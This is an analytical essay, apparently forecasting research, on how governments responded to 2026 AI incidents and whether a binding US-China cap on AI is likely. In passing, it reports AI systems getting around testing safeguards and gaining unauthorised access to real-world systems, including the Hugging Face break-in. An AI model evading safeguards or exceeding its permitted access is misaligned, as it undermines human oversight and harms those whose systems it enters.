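The LEAP threshold is the easiest to judge. Nobody has reported a death from these incidents or publicly estimated the damage at anywhere near $100 billion.

The workshop's definition is harder to apply. Senior officials did talk about AI risk. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke on 10 November of guarding against shared risks and of a direct line to China for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he was talking about AI in general, and the break-ins hurt nobody, so "disaster" is a strong word for them.

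The clearest official concern about the incidents came from 22 leaders who launched a joint appeal on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. The leaders of Australia, Germany, Canada and Singapore signed it, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council was represented. The appeal wouldn't count in the workshop's forecasts because the workshop counted only statements by officials of those five countries.

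There is little doubt that the capability trigger occurred, but its date depends on how the question is worded. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and on 1 September it said Astra had reached it. A question about a model that "may have reached" the level would have resolved more than three weeks earlier than one about a model that had reached it.

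If a platform had asked the capability version of the model question in early 2026, it would by now have annulled the "if No" forecasts, and the "if Yes" forecasts would depend on whether states sign a treaty. On the version with 50 deaths, both branches would still be open. Of two forecasters with identical views about AI and diplomacy, one could therefore have a forecast that is certain to be scored and the other a forecast that probably never will be.

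Officials became more alarmed about AI in 2026, even though nobody died in the year's incidents. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This comparison exaggerates the effect of the incidents, because most of the public had never used a chatbot in 2017, so the 2025 figure would be a better baseline. Still, the incidents seem to have had some of the effect expected of a warning shot, and a forecasting question based on a death toll would not count them.

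If the United States and China signed a cap in 2027 because the events of 2026 frightened them, and no larger disaster happened before 2029, the treaty would count as one signed without a crisis. This affects how to read the model question's conditional gap.

Even if states sign nothing in response to the incidents of 2026, a forecast that assumes no crisis now describes a world that has had small incidents. Suppose the chance of a binding cap is 2% with no incidents, 6% with small ones like those of 2026, and 10% after a disaster that kills 50 people. Once the small incidents have happened, accurate forecasts would be 10% if a disaster follows and 6% if none does. The gap would be 4 points, although the chance of a cap after a disaster is 8 points higher than in a world without incidents.

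### What governments did

The outcome in the model question requires a Yes in each of the last three columns.

| Date in 2026 | Step | United States and China both agreed? | Binding in international law? | Restricts AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US suspends foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | No, US only | No, but binding in US law | Yes |
| 21 September | Norway and Finland launch a call for control of frontier AI | No, neither | No | No |
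| 23 September | Heads of AI companies brief the UN Security Council | No decision to agree on | No | No |
| 25 September | US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No, US only | No | No, it covers companies' internal controls |
| November | New US curbs on China's access to AI technology | No, US only | No, but binding in US law | Yes, for China |
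| 19 November | Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of military AI | Yes | No written text | In principle |
| 23 November | Bridgetown call for an AI risk framework | No commitment from either | No | No |

No step meets all three conditions. The only steps with legal force were unilateral US restrictions on what foreigners could use, and the two governments' joint steps placed no legal limit on either of them.

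The order of 12 June was an export-control directive. It came after the models' release, so it did not count for LEAP's question, but it showed that the US government could restrict a leading developer quickly. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who expected early action had named the European Union as the earliest plausible source, because it would gain new powers under its AI Act in August. The American order came about two months before that.

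The directive came a month before the July break-in, so it couldn't have been a response to it. The two would still count as linked under a conditional question that didn't account for the order of events. The directive also let Americans use both models, so it looks more like an attempt to protect a national lead than one country's part of a mutual cap.

The White House accord is even less like a treaty. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a text on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that it was a voluntary agreement for the companies to police themselves. No other state took part. A forecasting question about "an agreement on AI safety signed by the United States government" might have resolved Yes because of it, which is one more reason to include the words "legally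 binding" in such questions and to name both states.

The Security Council could have imposed binding rules without a treaty, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 23 September 2026, but there is no sign that a binding resolution followed in the next two months. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the lack of one probably reflects the positions of those two governments more than that of the Council as a whole.

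### Washington and Beijing

The dialogue and incident channel of 25 September matter most for the model question because they involve the two states it names. Eleven days earlier, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. After the summit, analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI channel might matter more than the extension of the tariff truce.

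Each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both say the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange is to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

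Neither text suggests that the two governments meant to create legal duties, so this was most likely a political commitment. Even a binding version would have covered only communication. The nearest historical case, the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, specified what kind of accident states had to report. By contrast, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

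The two governments did move quickly, partly because they had much less to agree on than the states that negotiated the Chernobyl conventions. They announced the channel about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, while the conventions took five months. They had also held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, and the phrase "next exchange" suggests that they saw the new one as a continuation. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, before the break-in, and had a working relationship that could produce modest agreements on many subjects. Someone forecasting in June should have given a new US-China dialogue on AI a fair chance even without an incident.

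Events in November support a similar reading. Before travelling to China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful groundwork for a cap, because governments can't check each other's compliance without a common way of measuring what a model can do. Chatham House says China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes, but two governments can compare test methods without opening their data centres.

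Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI and drug controls, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The two governments were trying to reduce the risk of an AI accident while still competing to win the AI race. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the meeting, and that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

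Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed at the summit that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

The understanding comes closer to a limit than anything else the two governments did together in 2026, because it would rule out a way of using AI. But nobody signed anything, so it can't satisfy a forecast question that requires a signature. It also doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough, since a person who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without a clear list of the decisions that must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

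Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that year had no comparable incidents. The 2026 understanding is broader, but the earlier agreement makes it harder to attribute the whole idea to the incidents.

### The rest of the world

Other governments asked for more than the United States or China did. Norway and Finland called on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

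Under that proposal, a capability trigger would start a diplomatic procedure. If the institution had existed on 1 September, Astra might have led to a meeting of governments within weeks. The institution would also help forecasters, who could rely on a public body's finding instead of a company's announcement. However, the call doesn't specify the thresholds. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate them, along with any testing regime, and that the call is not binding.

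By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. These numbers matter little for the model question, which depends only on the United States and China.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risk that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants them to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

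Success would still not mean a treaty. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and noted that neither had backed earlier central safety initiatives.

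The change in attitudes among developing countries may matter more than the summit's text. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that states adopted in 2024. She told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries had suspected at the time that talk of "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. She now sees a consensus that governments need to discuss AI safety and manage the risks. A wider treaty would need these countries, although a cap signed only by the United States and China would not.

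The record is worse where governments were already discussing a binding text. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, and Goldberg describes a recent setback to efforts to negotiate a binding treaty. Berliner Zeitung reports that shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended the talks only until 2028. Twelve years of talks and a summer of AI incidents had not produced a treaty, even though autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than AI training. But the incidents had little to do with weapons, and military uses are probably the hardest for governments to give up.

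Some leaders proposed ways to restrict AI companies without a treaty. Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a contractual right to shut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, and agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. If large markets adopted such conditions, they could restrict AI companies quite severely, but a forecast that covers only a US-China treaty would not count them.

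### What governments were responding to

Even where a step followed the incidents, it's hard to say which event prompted it. The Norwegian and Finnish call mentions the AI break-ins first and then the warnings from scientists and executives. But in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, says that he and the Finnish president acted because people in AI companies had raised concerns about increasingly capable systems.

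If Støre is right, the call might have come without the break-ins, as long as the executives had still been worried. But the executives may have been worried partly because of the break-ins, and rapidly improving models contributed to both the break-ins and the worry. This common cause makes it hard to tell whether the break-ins led to the call, even with the text and one of its authors available.

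OpenAI named Astra as Critical only seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so everything from the September appeals onwards followed both an incident and a capability milestone. The dates therefore do little to separate their effects. A forecaster would need to see how governments respond to one without the other.

The order of 12 June comes closest to such a case, because it followed a capability milestone and came before the summer's incidents. It suggests that a capability can lead a government to impose legal limits before any harm occurs. The limits here applied to foreigners, and one example isn't enough to tell whether that is typical.

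The incidents are a limited guide to other crises because, as far as is publicly known, the agents belonged to American companies, and neither Washington nor Beijing could plausibly accuse the other of an attack. A cyberattack that one blamed on the other might have ended the talks that produced the channel.

### Treaty forecasts from June to December

In June, Metaculus forecasters gave an unconditional 9% chance of a US-China agreement before 2029 to limit frontier AI. Later values could have helped show whether each event changed forecasters' expectations, but nobody appears to have published a dated value for that question, or a comparable one, between July and early December.

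The other Metaculus series covers a different outcome, and the available values all come from before the incidents.

| Date | US and China both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| October 2025 | 16% | 25% | |

The Metaculus values from October 2024 are useful mainly for showing how much the forecasts ordinarily move. The forecast for 2030 fell by four points in a year without a major AI crisis, so a similar change in the second half of 2026 would not be convincing evidence that the break-ins had an effect, unless most of it came within a few days of a break-in.

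The June forecast provides a baseline for interpreting a December value. With the deadline six months closer, the 9% should have fallen to about 7% if nothing had changed. If it were still 9%, forecasters would have raised their estimate of the monthly chance of an agreement by about a quarter, although readers would naturally take the unchanged number to mean that the incidents had made no difference.

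Metaculus question pages include a timeline of the forecast, so a researcher with the underlying data could probably reconstruct how it moved around each event. This would be worth doing, particularly for the days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Until someone does, the objection that there is too little data applies to unconditional questions as well.

A Manifold market on an international treaty centred on AI in 2026 needs less interpretation. Its rules require a legally binding text with at least three signatory countries. A treaty like the Montreal Protocol would count, but declarations like those from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul would not. None of the steps from June to November qualifies. A US-China cap wouldn't qualify either unless another country joined, so the market could resolve No in a year when the model question resolved Yes.

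### How sceptics read 2026

Sceptics can point out that the measures that followed were largely voluntary, even though most of the conditions for stronger action were in place. The incidents were public, company leaders were asking for help, and more than a hundred heads of government had spoken about AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and called it "almost completely good", though he added that people had to be careful with it.

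Some critics think governments should not wait for a treaty. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants governments to enforce existing laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

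The 2026 record fits the claim that incidents don't lead quickly to binding limits, but it fits less well with the stronger claim that warning shots change almost nothing. Within about ten weeks, two rivals had agreed to set up an incident channel, and more than 20 leaders had asked for an institution with verification powers.

If the sceptics are right, states will keep responding as they have so far. The dialogue will produce general statements, the UN framework will be voluntary if it appears at all, and the legal restrictions will mostly be export controls. A larger incident would lead to more appeals and perhaps tougher national rules, but not to a cap.

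### How believers read 2026

People who expect a crisis to produce cooperation can reply that 2026 wasn't much of a crisis. Chatham House argues that a lasting system for governing AI may emerge only when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of working together. No government suffered much from the break-ins. Liao expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider".

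This reply is reasonable, but it can explain away any result. If a disaster kills 60 people and no treaty follows, someone can say the harm was still too small. A fixed threshold, such as the 50 deaths in the model question, prevents this because believers have to commit to a probability before they know how governments will react.

This reply is also unavailable to some people who campaign for limits on AI, because they think an incident that makes leaders see the danger to themselves will be enough, even if no one dies. By their account, the break-in at Hugging Face was the right sort of event, so the lack of binding limits so far is more of a problem for their view. They can still say that attention has risen quickly and that policy takes time. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders'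 September calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow.

The best argument for still expecting the events of 2026 to lead to binding limits is that little time has passed. Counting from July 2026, a response as fast as the Chernobyl conventions would come in December 2026, one as fast as the test ban in May 2027, and one as fast as the Montreal Protocol in November 2028. Only the first of these dates is close, and the Chernobyl conventions did not limit anything.

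By a rough calculation, the absence of a US-China cap in the first five months is only weak evidence about whether one will follow. Suppose a believer gives a 30% chance of a cap within three years of incidents like these, and a sceptic gives 5%. If the monthly chance is constant, the believer's forecast implies a 95% chance of no cap in the first five months, and the sceptic's implies 99%. An observer who initially found them equally credible should now give the sceptic a 51% chance of being right. If there is still no cap in July 2029, that rises only to 58%.

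The Cold War gives only limited support to those who see the incident channel between Washington and Beijing as a first stage toward binding limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the nuclear test ban about six weeks later. But they had already been negotiating the ban for years, so the hotline didn't start the process. Washington and Beijing have announced their channel without any known draft of a cap, and Guterres is only now asking other governments to begin talks on something weaker.

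If the believers are right, the two governments should soon use the channel to define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one, and compare tests of the same models. Some of that work might appear around the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again, though 2027 is more realistic. After a deadlier incident, believers would expect negotiators to have a draft limit within months.

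A written definition of a serious incident would be modest evidence for the believers, since two governments might agree on one just to prevent misunderstandings. A joint method for checking what happens in each other's data centres would be much stronger evidence, because governments have little use for it unless they are considering limits.
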